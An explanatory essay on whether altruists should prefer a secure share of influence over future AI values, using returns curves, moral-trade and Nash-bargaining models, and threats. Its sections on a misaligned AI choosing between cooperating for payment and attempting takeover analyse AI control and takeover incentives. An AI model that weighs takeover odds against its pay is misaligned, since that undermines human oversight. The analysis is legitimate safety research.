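# Should altruists be risk-averse about how much their values shape future AI?

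## The question, and why the shape of returns decides it

Some altruists try to improve the long-run future by influencing the values of advanced AI systems, meaning the goals those systems pursue and the principles they weigh when goals conflict. A set of values might guide everything that advanced AI does, a tenth of it, or none of it. So an altruist can aim for modest but fairly secure influence, or gamble on a large amount.

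Suppose an altruist must choose between two options. One guarantees their values 10% of the influence over advanced AI. The other is a gamble that gives their values a 20% chance of having all the influence, and otherwise none. The gamble offers twice as much influence on average, but it carries an 80% chance of getting none.

The answer depends mostly on how much good a tenth of the influence would do compared with all of it. If a tenth would do a tenth of the good, the gamble is better on average. If a tenth would do half of the good, the secure option is much better, even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

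### How values get into an AI, and why that might matter for long

Developers shape an AI's values partly by choosing which behaviour to reward in training (the training target). They can also write down principles, in a document often called a constitution, and train the model to act on them. These documents can be very specific. One constitution in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) consists of eight first-person statements, including that "money, compute, and other assets have steeply diminishing marginal utility for me". Other statements in the same paper give the formula for comparing gambles and describe the strength of the model's caution as "a setting rather than a fixed fact about me". Somebody has to choose that setting, so the remaining route, control, matters too. An AI that reliably follows instructions will mostly promote the values of whoever gives them.

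Altruists who work on this tend to expect the influence to last. Software doesn't age, and a copy can have exactly the same goals as the original. If AI systems come to design their successors and run large parts of the economy and government, the goals of early systems could keep steering events long after the people who set them have died. This is a conjecture, since the goals might drift or somebody might replace them, but the stakes could be large if it holds. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, roughly estimates humanity's chance of surviving this century at above 80%, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. If these personal estimates are anywhere near right, there is a great deal to gain from better values in a future that survives.

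### A test for choosing between a secured share and a bet

Call the fraction of influence that a set of values holds its *share*, s, or equally its *representation*. The influence may be over the goals of advanced AI or over the resources that AI directs. The *returns curve*, V(s), measures how good the future is, by the altruist's own values, when those values hold share s. The scale runs from V(0) = 0 to V(1) = 1, so V(0.10) = 0.3 would mean that a tenth of the influence achieves 30% of the improvement that full influence would bring. (The choice of zero and unit is harmless. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit rank days the same way, and the same goes for rescaled values here.)

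The curve is *concave* if each extra bit of share adds less than the last, *linear* if each bit adds the same, and *convex* if each bit adds more.

A *secured share* s is worth V(s). An *all-or-nothing bet* gives the altruist's values the whole with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its expected value, meaning the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, is

p × V(1) + (1 − p) × V(0) = p.

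The secured share therefore beats the bet exactly when V(s) is greater than p. In the running example, s is 0.10 and p is 0.20, and the only thing left to find out is whether V(0.10) exceeds 0.20. Different curves give different answers:

| Returns curve | Value of a secured 10% | Better option | Secured share that would match the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(s) = s² (convex) | 0.01 | the bet | 45% |
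| V(s) = s (linear) | 0.10 | the bet | 20% |
| V(s) = s^0.8 (slightly concave) | 0.16 | the bet | 13% |
| V(s) = √s (more concave) | 0.32 | the secured share | 4% |

If returns are linear, the bet is worth 0.20 and the guaranteed 10% share is worth 0.10. If value is instead the square root of the share, the bet is still worth 0.20 but the guaranteed share is worth 0.32, and even a guaranteed 4% would be as good as the bet.

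An altruist is *risk-averse over share* if, given two prospects with the same expected share, they prefer the less spread out one. By Jensen's inequality, when returns are concave, the expected value of a gamble over shares is at most the value of holding the gamble's average share for certain. When returns are convex it is at least that value, and when they are linear the two are equal. So an altruist with concave returns who simply maximises expected value will act as a risk-averse person would.

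This settles little, though, because Jensen's inequality compares a 20% chance of the whole with a certain 20%, while the running example compares it with a certain 10%. The certain option is worse in the running example, and the slightly concave curve in the table isn't concave enough to make up the difference. Among curves of the form s raised to a power, the power has to be below about 0.7 for the certain 10% to be the better choice. An argument for caution from diminishing returns therefore needs an estimate of how fast returns diminish.

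The test also assumes that having no share is equally bad however it comes about. But a failed bet could leave things worse than ordinary exclusion would, for example by provoking a hostile reaction. If L is the extra loss on the same scale, the bet is worth 0.20 − 0.80 × L. Even with linear returns, the secured 10% is then worth more whenever L is above 0.125.

Elliott Thornley and MacAskill use the same arithmetic for a different purpose in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They imagine a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, which can either cooperate for pay or attempt a takeover that it thinks has a 50% chance of success. If the AI values resources linearly, it will cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. If its utility curve is concave, it will accept far less. In one of their examples, the AI gets utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) from wealth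 of w dollars, a curve so flat at the top that the AI values the whole universe hardly more than a few hundred dollars. If the AI thinks it has a 51% chance of being paid, an offer of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds the takeover's expected utility of 0.50 once x reaches about $394.

Thornley and MacAskill ask which curve developers should try to give an AI, and they can recommend a strange one if it makes the AI safer. Altruists can't choose their own curve this way. They have to find out its shape, which depends on what they value and on what others would do with the rest of the influence.

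### Three reasons for caution that people run together

Two altruists might both take the certain 10% and agree about very little else.

The first altruist might have concave returns and no dislike of risk. On the square-root curve, the secured share has the higher expected value. Forethought made this point in reply to a reader of the proposal about AIs, saying that risk aversion that comes from diminishing marginal utility is compatible with maximising expected utility. Economists usually mean this kind of risk aversion.

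The other altruist might think that returns are linear and still take the 10%, giving up half the expected value to avoid an 80% chance of nothing. If returns are linear, that choice doesn't maximise expected value. Justifying it requires a decision rule that penalises spread in value itself, such as the risk-weighted theories, which give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would warrant. This position is much more contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality and lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it.

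Infinite or unbounded value, a separate item on that list, raises a further reason for caution. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, then a tiny probability of a good enough outcome will outweigh any ordinary benefit. Philosophers call letting such probabilities decide what you do fanaticism, and some people reject it. Their objection doesn't apply to the running example, because a 20% chance isn't tiny, but it would matter to an altruist with a one-in-a-billion chance of shaping everything.

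An example from ordinary charity distinguishes the three. An essay called *On expected utility, part 2* considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which is ten lives on average. If each life counts as much as the next, returns are linear, so diminishing returns give no reason to prefer the certain life. Aversion to spread in value might still favour it. A refusal to act on tiny probabilities might too, but only for someone who considers 1% tiny. The essay defends the gamble, arguing that the upside is sometimes worth it even though the gambler will predictably lose. It also concedes that expected utility maximisation requires consistency but doesn't determine how much each outcome is worth.

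To keep the reasons for risk aversion separate, V has to measure how good a future is independently of anyone's attitude to gambles. Suppose we instead called a future X twice as good as Y when a 50–50 gamble between X and early extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain. The numbers would then already include any dislike of spread, which would look like a concave curve.

### The exchange that raised the question

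The suggestion that altruists should be risk-averse about representation appeared by mid-September 2022, in the comments on a post by Joshua Clymer on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Clymer's side of the discussion, written under the user name Joshc, is in *All of Joshc's Comments + Replies*. The post assumed total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, and concluded that the expected value of the future depends almost entirely on the probability of getting a utilitarian AI. Clymer assumed that a superintelligence with ordinary human values would fill the reachable galaxies with 10 billion happy people per star, and estimated that an AI that turned all available energy into good experiences would produce at least 10^15 times as much value. Another commenter, Larks, objected that forecasters expect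 more than 10 billion people on a single planet with present-day technology, so Clymer's estimate of the gap was probably too high.

A commenter called Mau made a more basic objection. Mau thought an AI with *partly* utilitarian values might be worth about half as much as a fully utilitarian one, because common human values and utilitarian values can both be mostly satisfied. It also seemed more than a few times as likely. Mau's reasons were that most developers would rather build in several values than one, that outside political pressure favors the same choice, and that losing the race to build an AI is less of a disaster for everyone else if the AI is pluralistic. The test above treated the partial share as certain. If its probability is q instead, it beats the bet when q × V(s) is greater than p.

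Zach Stein-Perlman thought that powerful optimisation for anything other than utility would produce almost no utility. Mau replied by describing a universe in which about half of the resources serve utilitarianism, the other half serve another value for which more resources are also always better, and a few planets go to ordinary human values. By utilitarian standards, that universe is about half as good as a fully utilitarian one. Stein-Perlman accepted the arithmetic but thought a compromise was less likely than a single agent having all the influence.

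Joshc at first sided with Stein-Perlman, citing the 10^15 figure, but later withdrew that comment. Mau had pointed out that the figure compares a utilitarian AI with one that gives utilitarianism almost no representation, whereas the AI under discussion gave it more than 10%. Joshc then conceded that "the framework I presented in this post is wrong" and that partly utilitarian AI has the higher expected value. At about the same time, after the argument with Stein-Perlman, Mau was no longer confident that partly utilitarian AI was so much more likely, and guessed only that neither possibility mattered more than ten times as much as the other.

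In Joshc's repaired framework, altruists care about the probability of misalignment and the expected representation of utilitarianism if alignment succeeds. Maximising expected representation is the right policy if returns are linear, as they are in Mau's half-and-half universe. But Mau then noticed that "representation" could mean either the percentage of utilitarian delegates in an imagined parliament of values (s) or how good the outcome is compared with the utilitarian best (V(s)), and that the two need not move together. If the other delegates are all scope-insensitive, so that a small part of the available resources nearly satisfies them, utilitarians might need only 5% of the seats to get more than half of what they want. In that case, Mau wrote, it may make sense to be risk-averse about representation and to maximise the chance that some compromise happens.

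If that guess is right and V(0.05) is above 0.5, a secured 5% beats a coin flip for everything, although the coin flip has ten times the expected share. In the running example, the certain 10% beats the 20% bet by a wide margin. A curve that steep would justify caution without any unusual decision rule. However, Mau offered the guess as a conditional and openly stated the assumption behind it, that nearly all the popular rivals to utilitarianism are easy to satisfy with few resources.

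## How compromise can make a small share worth a lot

Mau's guess that 5% of the seats might secure more than half of the value depends on what everyone else wants. Values are *satiable* if a small part of the available resources can almost fully meet them. They are *linear* if twice the resources, used equally well, do twice the good, without limit. Suppose a few altruists with linear values share the future with a large majority whose values are satiable. The majority can get almost everything it wants and still leave nearly all of the resources. If the altruists end up with the rest, they can do most of the good they would have done with total influence.

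In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a hypothetical compromise between a majority with fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group of total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while the utilitarians settle all the other reachable galaxies and run them on utilitarian principles. Each group gets a future very close to the best it could have hoped for.

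The majority's part of the deal takes up only a small fraction of the available resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, puts the Milky Way at 100 to 400 billion stars and the Virgo Supercluster, the much larger group of galaxies around it, at about 200 trillion. A majority that kept the Milky Way would therefore have roughly one star in a thousand, even if nobody ever travelled beyond the supercluster. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider a more extreme split, with 0.01% of resources going to humans and 99.99% to digital minds that get far more wellbeing from each unit of resources. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be over 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger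 than today's.

In all these cases, a group's share of influence before the deal, which is the s in V(s), can be very different from its share of resources afterwards. Trade can therefore make V steeply concave even for an altruist whose values are linear in resources.

### What the parties can trade

The altruists have to offer the majority something in return for the distant galaxies. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) calls such deals moral trades, meaning trades made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria, a vegetarian, starts giving 1% of her income to fight global poverty, and in return her friend Paul, who already gives 10% of his, stops eating meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and Victoria wouldn't give that much just for the sake of the poor, but both prefer the deal to no deal.

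Moorhouse and MacAskill expect several differences of this kind to survive even in a technologically mature society. Some groups might care especially about our own solar system, while others don't mind where their resources are. Some might want rocky planets at a habitable distance from a star, or want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some might want goods soon, perhaps to benefit people who are already alive, while others are happy to wait. Some risks may also remain. For example, even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious group could trade its claim on that galaxy for something more certain. An altruist who cares only about the total amount of good is a convenient partner for most of these trades, because they are willing to take resources that are remote, late or uncertain.

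The parties can also find a single use of resources that serves both sets of values, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a *hybrid good*. For example, hedonists who care only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might build one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. This can be better for both groups than dividing the resources.

Hybrid goods can change the terms of a bargain too. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants as many paperclips as possible and another, half as powerful, that wants as many staples as possible. Splitting resources by power would give the staple faction a third. But suppose paperclips can be put inside staples, but staples can't be put inside paperclips. The staple faction can then offer to include some paperclips in exchange for more than a third of the resources, and both factions gain.

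People with similar values don't always gain much by trading with each other. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but favor different deities, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Each could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. The same might be true of two altruists who agree that the universe should contain as much wellbeing as possible but disagree about which experiences are best.

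### Compromise as insurance

Tomasik's essay set out much of this argument in July 2013, drawing heavily on Shulman's ideas. Its main example is a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if that means eliminating most habitats. Whoever builds the first artificial general intelligence will decide what happens to wild ecosystems. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each.

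But the ecologists care more about the diversity of species, and about large animals, than about the number of insects. The welfarists could eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes this might still be worth about 60 to the ecologists. If so, both sides get 60 for certain, instead of the expected 50 from the race. On a graph of what the two sides can get, the possible compromises lie on a curve that bulges above the straight line that represents gambling on which side wins.

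Compromise can produce gains in two ways. First, even parties that are indifferent to risk can swap resources they value differently. A paperclip maker needs planets with iron, for example, while someone who wants to run simulations of happy minds mostly needs stars for energy. Second, a satiable party gains from removing the risk of getting nothing. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants just one immortal copy of herself. She has little use for the rest of the universe, so she should care almost entirely about the probability of getting that copy, and a compromise might raise this far above her chance of winning everything. Only one side has to be satiable for both to gain. Similarly, an insurance company doesn't mind gambling with a few thousand dollars, but its customers do, so both gain from the policy. If neither side is satiable and they don't value any resources differently, the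 gain disappears. A paperclip maximiser would then be indifferent between a certain two thirds of the universe and a two-thirds chance of all of it.

Economic growth makes the insurance more attractive. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Eric Drexler considers two parties whose utility rises with the logarithm of their resources. In this example, each starts with half of what exists and can either settle for half of a larger total or try to grab 90% of it. A party whose grab fails keeps only its original resources. If total resources grow by 50%, grabbing is better whenever its chance of success is above 41%. If they grow a thousandfold, that threshold rises to 92%, because going from half to 90% adds little utility compared with the growth itself. Any risk of a destructive war raises the required chance further. This reasoning doesn't apply to a party with linear values, which cares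 about the missing 40% just as much after the growth as before.

### A bargain with numbers

We need a theory of bargaining to say who gets what. The mathematician John Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they strike no bargain. Tomasik applies it to a version of his race in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. On his assumed curve, the ecologists end up with about 88 and the welfarists with about 34, so the weaker side does well but still gets far less than everything it wants.

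It can do much better if the stronger side is easier to satisfy. As an illustration, suppose an altruist with linear values gets a fraction x of all resources and a satiable majority gets the remaining fraction, y. The altruist's utility is x, and the majority's is 1 − e^(−100y), so that 1% of the resources already gives the majority 63% of what it could ever want. Suppose that both get nothing without a deal. To represent unequal power, give the altruist a bargaining weight of 5% and the majority 95%, and use these as exponents on the gains. The Nash solution then maximises

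x^0.05 × (1 − e^(−100y))^0.95, where x + y = 1.

At the maximum, shifting a sliver of resources between the parties no longer raises the product, which happens when

0.05 / (1 − y) = 95 / (e^(100y) − 1).

The solution is y ≈ 0.075. So the majority takes about 7.5% of the resources, which gives it more than 99.9% of what it wants, and the altruist gets about 92.5%. With linear utility on both sides, the altruist would get only 5%. The cases in between show how quickly the majority has to reach satiety:

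| Majority's utility | How much of the value of having everything it gets from 10% | Altruist's resources after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−100y) | over 99.9% | 92.5% |
| 1 − e^(−10y) | 63% | 54% |
| 1 − e^(−y) | 15% | 8% |
| y (linear) | 10% | 5% |

In the third row, the majority has diminishing returns, but they hardly help the altruist. For the altruist to gain much, the majority has to stop caring much about extra galaxies while most are still left to divide, rather than just care somewhat less about each extra one.

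If the majority is as easy to satisfy as in the top row, a bargaining weight of 10% gets the altruist about 93% of the resources. V(0.10) is then 0.93, and the certain 10% in the running example is worth more than four times as much as the 20% bet. But a weight of 1% would still get the altruist about 91%, so nearly all the value comes from having some bargaining weight, and raising it from 1% to 10% adds only about two percentage points.

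That should make us suspicious, because the altruist's leverage in this model comes mostly from the assumption that both parties get nothing without a deal. This assumption lets someone with 1% of the bargaining weight leave everyone else with nothing, and it's hard to see why a real majority couldn't prevent that.

Suppose instead that the alternative to a deal is a winner-takes-all contest, which the majority has a 95% chance of winning. The contest is worth 0.95 to the majority and 0.05 to the altruist. The majority will accept any certain share y for which 1 − e^(−100y) is greater than 0.95, which means any share above about 3%. The altruist will accept any certain share above 5%. Both sides therefore gain from any deal that gives the altruist between 5% and about 97% of the resources. Nash's solution with equal weights, which accounts for the difference in power only through the odds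 of the contest, again gives the altruist about 92.5%. If the majority also has 95% of the bargaining weight, the altruist still gets about 90%.

The majority has reason to accept this deal as insurance, even though it was very likely to win everything. It gives up resources it has almost no use for and, in return, eliminates its 5% chance of ending up with nothing.

The altruist's leverage vanishes if there is no contest. Suppose each party already owns its share, 5% or 95%, of one uniform resource, and that its ownership is secure. The majority has no risk to insure against. The altruist can offer it only more of the same resource, and any transfer makes one side worse off, so the altruist stays at 5%. The majority's satiability doesn't help at all, although the majority could hand over most of what it owns and hardly notice. (Cutting its holding from 95% to 10% would lower its utility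 by less than 0.00005.)

Because the majority would lose so little from the transfer, it would accept almost any favour in return, but the altruist has none to offer. A deal becomes possible again if the resources are slightly less uniform. Suppose each party owns its percentage of every galaxy, and the majority cares only about the Milky Way. The altruist can then trade its 5% of the Milky Way for the majority's 95% of every other galaxy, and both gain. So whether a secured share is worth much more than its size depends on what would happen without a deal as well as on what the majority values. Either the majority must have something to fear if there is no deal, or the altruist must have something to trade that the majority still wants.

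### When the satiable party is an AI

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill use the same mechanism, with a misaligned AI as the satiable party and humanity as the party that keeps the rest. The $394 that outbids a 50% chance of ruling the universe is one case of a general formula. Suppose the AI's utility from wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−αw), so that a larger α makes it easier to satisfy. Let S be the probability it gives to a successful takeover and P the probability it gives to humans paying up if it cooperates. It will cooperate for a payment of x dollars if

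x > (1/α) × ln(P / (P − S)).

In the earlier example, where α = 0.01, P = 0.51 and S = 0.50, an AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year would accept a wage of about 10 cents a day. A deal could be affordable even if the AI were much harder to satisfy. With α = 0.000001, it would be nearly risk-neutral in gambles over a thousand dollars or so, but would still settle for about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day.

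As S approaches P in the formula, the payment needed for a deal rises without limit. Once the AI considers a successful takeover at least as likely as payment, no offer is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be in this position. They would rather make deals with earlier systems, which have more reason to doubt that a rebellion would work.

An altruist bargaining with a human majority has to accept the majority's tastes, but developers might be able to train an AI to be satiable. Such training could have unwanted effects. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that it also made models favor immediate rewards more, and cautions against using it as a safety layer until researchers understand such side effects.

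### Whether the parties would keep the deal

The same formula applies to the majority in the winner-takes-all contest, and it shows that the deal depends mainly on whether the majority can trust the altruist. Suppose the parties agree on a split before they know who will win, and the winner then has to hand over the other side's part. An altruist who wins and breaks the promise gains another 7.5% of the universe and leaves the majority with nothing, while a majority that does the same gains almost nothing, because the agreed split already nearly satisfied it.

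If the majority thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that a victorious altruist would keep the promise, it will demand at least 4.6% of the resources instead of 3%. If it thinks the altruist would never keep it, the insurance is worthless and no deal is possible. Ord points out that this is a particular problem for consequentialists, because most forms of consequentialism imply that someone who has already got what they wanted should break the deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it won't harm anyone's reputation.

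Ord uses *factual trust* to mean confidence that the other side will do its part. He thinks penalties, or money held by a third party, can often make up for a lack of it. *Counterfactual trust* is harder to establish, because Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know. Similarly, an altruist might gain nothing by trading for distant galaxies that the majority was never going to use.

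Surveys offer some evidence of how people react to much smaller moral trades. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they were about to give $100 to a political cause while a stranger gave $100 to the opposing one. He then asked whether they would agree that both should give the money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were Democratic and Republican, 86.2% said yes, as did 73% when they were pro-choice and pro-life. In a later survey, Pelc tried to make the deal less appealing by asking only Democrats and Republicans, in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and by replacing the hospital with public parks. About 83% still agreed, including 78% of strong partisans. Asked for their main concern, more people in the original survey chose distrust of the other person than any moral objection.

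These were hypothetical choices about $100, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone would give up galaxies. They do suggest that many people don't object to bargaining with moral opponents as such, but it is harder to find somewhere to do it. A website called RePledge, which would have let Democrats and Republicans cancel out their donations in this way, never carried out a trade. Ord guessed that the legal status of political donations was the reason, while Pelc says the money ran out.

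Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future with superintelligence, which could make contracts unbreakable and greatly reduce the effort of negotiating. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future that both humans and digital minds would like than to make sure that neither group can trample the other later, when the balance of power may have changed. Tomasik similarly worries that AI development might leave one faction in control, with no opposition to hold it to its promises. A promise of 92.5% is worth about that much only if somebody will still be able to enforce it, and the mathematics of the bargain can't show whether anyone will.

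It is also unclear when altruists should bargain. Tomasik compares a growing moral movement to a startup whose founders could sell now or hold out for a better price. He expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he wouldn't accept an early compromise that offered little. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to settle sooner. People who bargain today might be content with the things that satisfy them quickly. Once they are very rich and have those things, they may value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and so demand much more in return for compromising. Waiting could therefore increase an altruist's influence while reducing how much each bit of it can achieve through bargaining.

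### How much trade might add to the value of the future

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it could be. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, he moved his estimate closer to 10% after encountering some of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. He and Moorhouse measure value by the correct moral view, whatever that turns out to be, so an altruist can read the figure as an estimate of V only if their own values are close to correct.

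Much of the optimism comes from the possibility of trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people will come to hold the right values and act on them, but more plausible that some people will and that they will then bargain with everyone else. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, his summary of the essay, MacAskill calls this the most likely route to a near-best future. He thinks the possibility is enough to raise the expected value comfortably above 1%, at least if we set aside the risk of futures with enormous amounts of suffering.

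An expected value of 5–10% is far below the 92.5% in the illustration, which assumed that the altruist took part in the bargaining, that the majority was easily satisfied and that everyone kept the deal. Suppose successful trade led to a future 90% as good as the best, and all other futures were worth nothing. MacAskill's estimate would then imply only about a 6–11% chance that trade succeeds. Trade could fail in many ways. If a few people hold all the power, the right values may not be represented among them. If decisions go by majority vote, the majority might ban whatever the minority values most, even if the majority would lose very little by allowing it. Groups could also use threats to extract resources from each other. And people who have already satisfied the wants that take few resources might start competing for the distant galaxies too.

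## When returns to a share are linear or increasing

An altruist with 5% of the bargaining weight could end up with about 92.5% of the resources, but only if the majority is easy to satisfy, the majority bargains rather than threatening or outvoting the altruist, and the parties can divide the universe between them. Without these conditions, returns to a share become linear or increasing, and the 20% bet can be better than the certain 10%.

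### Rivals who also want everything

Suppose the majority's values are linear too, but it wants something different from what the altruist wants. Every galaxy that goes to one side is then lost to the other. A tenth of the resources does a tenth of the good, and V(s) = s. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains from trade are especially unlikely in this case, because the most efficient way to serve each view is probably very specific and a compromise would serve both badly.

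A hybrid good could still help. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two linear traders with a galaxy each can at most double what they get, even with a hybrid that is almost perfect for both. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that is nearly optimal for 100 value systems.

An altruist with a small share could gain proportionally more, but the hybrid has to be very good. Suppose the altruist owns 10% of the resources, a linear rival owns 90%, and each unit spent on the hybrid gives both of them a fraction h of what their own favourite use would. If a fraction z of all resources goes to the hybrid and the rest to what the rival wants, the altruist gets hz and the rival gets 1 − z(1 − h). Nash's solution with equal weights maximises

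(hz − 0.10) × (0.10 − z(1 − h)),

and the altruist ends up with 0.05 / (1 − h). A hybrid that is 60% as good as the ideal for each side raises the altruist from 0.10 to only 0.125. The certain 10% doesn't match the 20% bet until h reaches 75%.

Similar values don't make a good hybrid more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe Annie and Bob, who worship different deities, as a case of the "narcissism of small differences", which could easily divide altruists too. Two classical utilitarians might disagree about what pleasure is and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. If each wants to fill the universe with a different experience, each gains in proportion to their share of resources, at the other's expense.

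One important exception is a case Forethought describes, in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. Acting separately, they would all simulate themselves. If they all switched to the shared good, each would gain a thousandfold, because they would give up one galaxy of simulations for a million galaxies of something a thousandth as valuable to them. For an altruist who cares only about the shared good, the share of the universe devoted to it would rise from a millionth to all of it.

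So linear rivals are much less of a problem if they care even slightly about what the altruist wants. But each of them would prefer that the others switch while they keep simulating themselves. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this. A contract that needs everyone's signature fails if one person refuses, and one that needs 90% tempts people to hold out and let others contribute. Forethought prefers a government that can tax people, so the altruist would be relying on political institutions as well as shared values.

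### How many linear rivals there might be

In a mixed population, the satiable people can trade away nearly all of the distant galaxies, and the linear people then have to divide them. Suppose they do so in proportion to their influence. If the altruist has share s, and a fraction r of everyone else's influence belongs to linear rivals, the altruist gets roughly

V(s) = s / (s + r(1 − s)).

For an altruist with 10% of the influence, this gives:

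| Linear rivals' part of everyone else's influence | Altruist's resources after trade |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 44% | 20% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 100% | 10% |

The secured share therefore beats the 20% bet as long as linear rivals hold less than about 44% of the remaining influence.

Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, the corresponding figure among people with linear preferences of any kind is about 10 in N. This most naturally means that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If 1 person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would then get about 1% of the distant galaxies. On a more hopeful reading, 10 in N people have linear preferences, so altruists make up a tenth of them and get about a tenth of the galaxies, however rare altruists are.

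On the first reading, about a tenth of all people have linear preferences. As long as altruists are rare, the curve is then almost straight, but about ten times as steep as it would be without trade. Altruists choosing between a certain 0.1% and a 50% chance of 0.2% have almost no reason to prefer either. But if the alternative is a gamble on the whole universe, they should count their 0.1% as nearly 1%.

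Both readings treat altruists as a single group. If altruists disagree about what to do with the galaxies, each faction has to count the others as rivals, so its own share is smaller.

The number of linear rivals could also grow. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that enormous wealth and reflection aided by superintelligence might lead more people to linear preferences, including selfish ones. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about giving nearby resources to everyday values and distant ones to cosmic values, describes less deliberate routes. People with modest wants might tell their AIs to make as much money as possible, and the AIs would then compete for the stars on their behalf. Long competition might also favour whoever plans furthest ahead and wants the most.

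Competition for status might have the same effect, since someone who wants to own more than their neighbour never has enough. The essay replies that status depends more on the price of what people own than on the quantity, so scarce land near Earth might confer more status than a distant galaxy. The essay still gives the whole arrangement only about a 5% chance of happening, although that estimate also covers obstacles such as early extinction.

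### Threats

An actor can also extract resources by committing to produce something that others consider bad. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If Bob gives in, those resources go to uses he doesn't value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer.

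Threats do the most damage in the middle of the returns curve, where an altruist with a modest share of influence has something to lose and others are powerful enough that they might take it. An altruist with no influence has nothing to hand over, and one with all of it has nobody to fear. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion works, notes a related drawback: spreading one's values makes extortionists more likely to target them.

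On the square-root curve, a certain 10% is worth 0.32 and the 20% bet is worth 0.20, so the bet would be the better choice if the expected loss from threats to a altruist holding the 10% were more than 0.12. This assumes the altruist loses nothing more if the bet fails, but the remaining parties could threaten one another with things the altruist also hates, such as suffering.

The loss from threats is greatest for people who weigh bads heavily against goods. Suppose trade gives an altruist 92.5% of the resources, but 1% of all resources goes into carrying out threats. If the altruist thinks a unit of resources spent on the worst things does as much harm as 100 units spent on the best things do good, the threats do slightly more harm than the altruist's share does good. That is worse than having no share, provided there would have been no such threats without one. Moorhouse and MacAskill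 add that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

Better technology for keeping promises doesn't remove the problem, because the unbreakable contracts that would make a bargain over galaxies trustworthy could also make a threat believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

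Possible victims have some defences. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can destroy all of Bob's money at a cost of $500, and demands $1,000 not to. If Bob can destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and is certain to do so if she attacks, carrying out her threat would cost her $2,500, which makes it much less attractive. An altruist with a small share may be too weak to retaliate alone, but could join a coalition whose members promise to defend each other.

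Another defence is to give an AI agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that people will threaten instead of what its owner cares about. The owner is then unharmed if the threat is carried out. For example, Bob could make his agent object as much to Alice burning $100 of her own money as to her spending it on advertisements attacking his business. She could then threaten to burn the money, and Bob would lose nothing if the agent refused to pay.

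Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested ways to build this into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Two methods worked much better than explaining the idea in a prompt. The first was further training, for which they used GPT-3.5, an old model. The second had the model detect the threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh context. The second method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

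Surrogate goals would mainly help altruists who fear the suffering that threats might cause. Tobias Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that these goals don't stop the extortionist from getting resources. An agent with a surrogate goal should give in to threats about as often as before.

### Votes and thresholds

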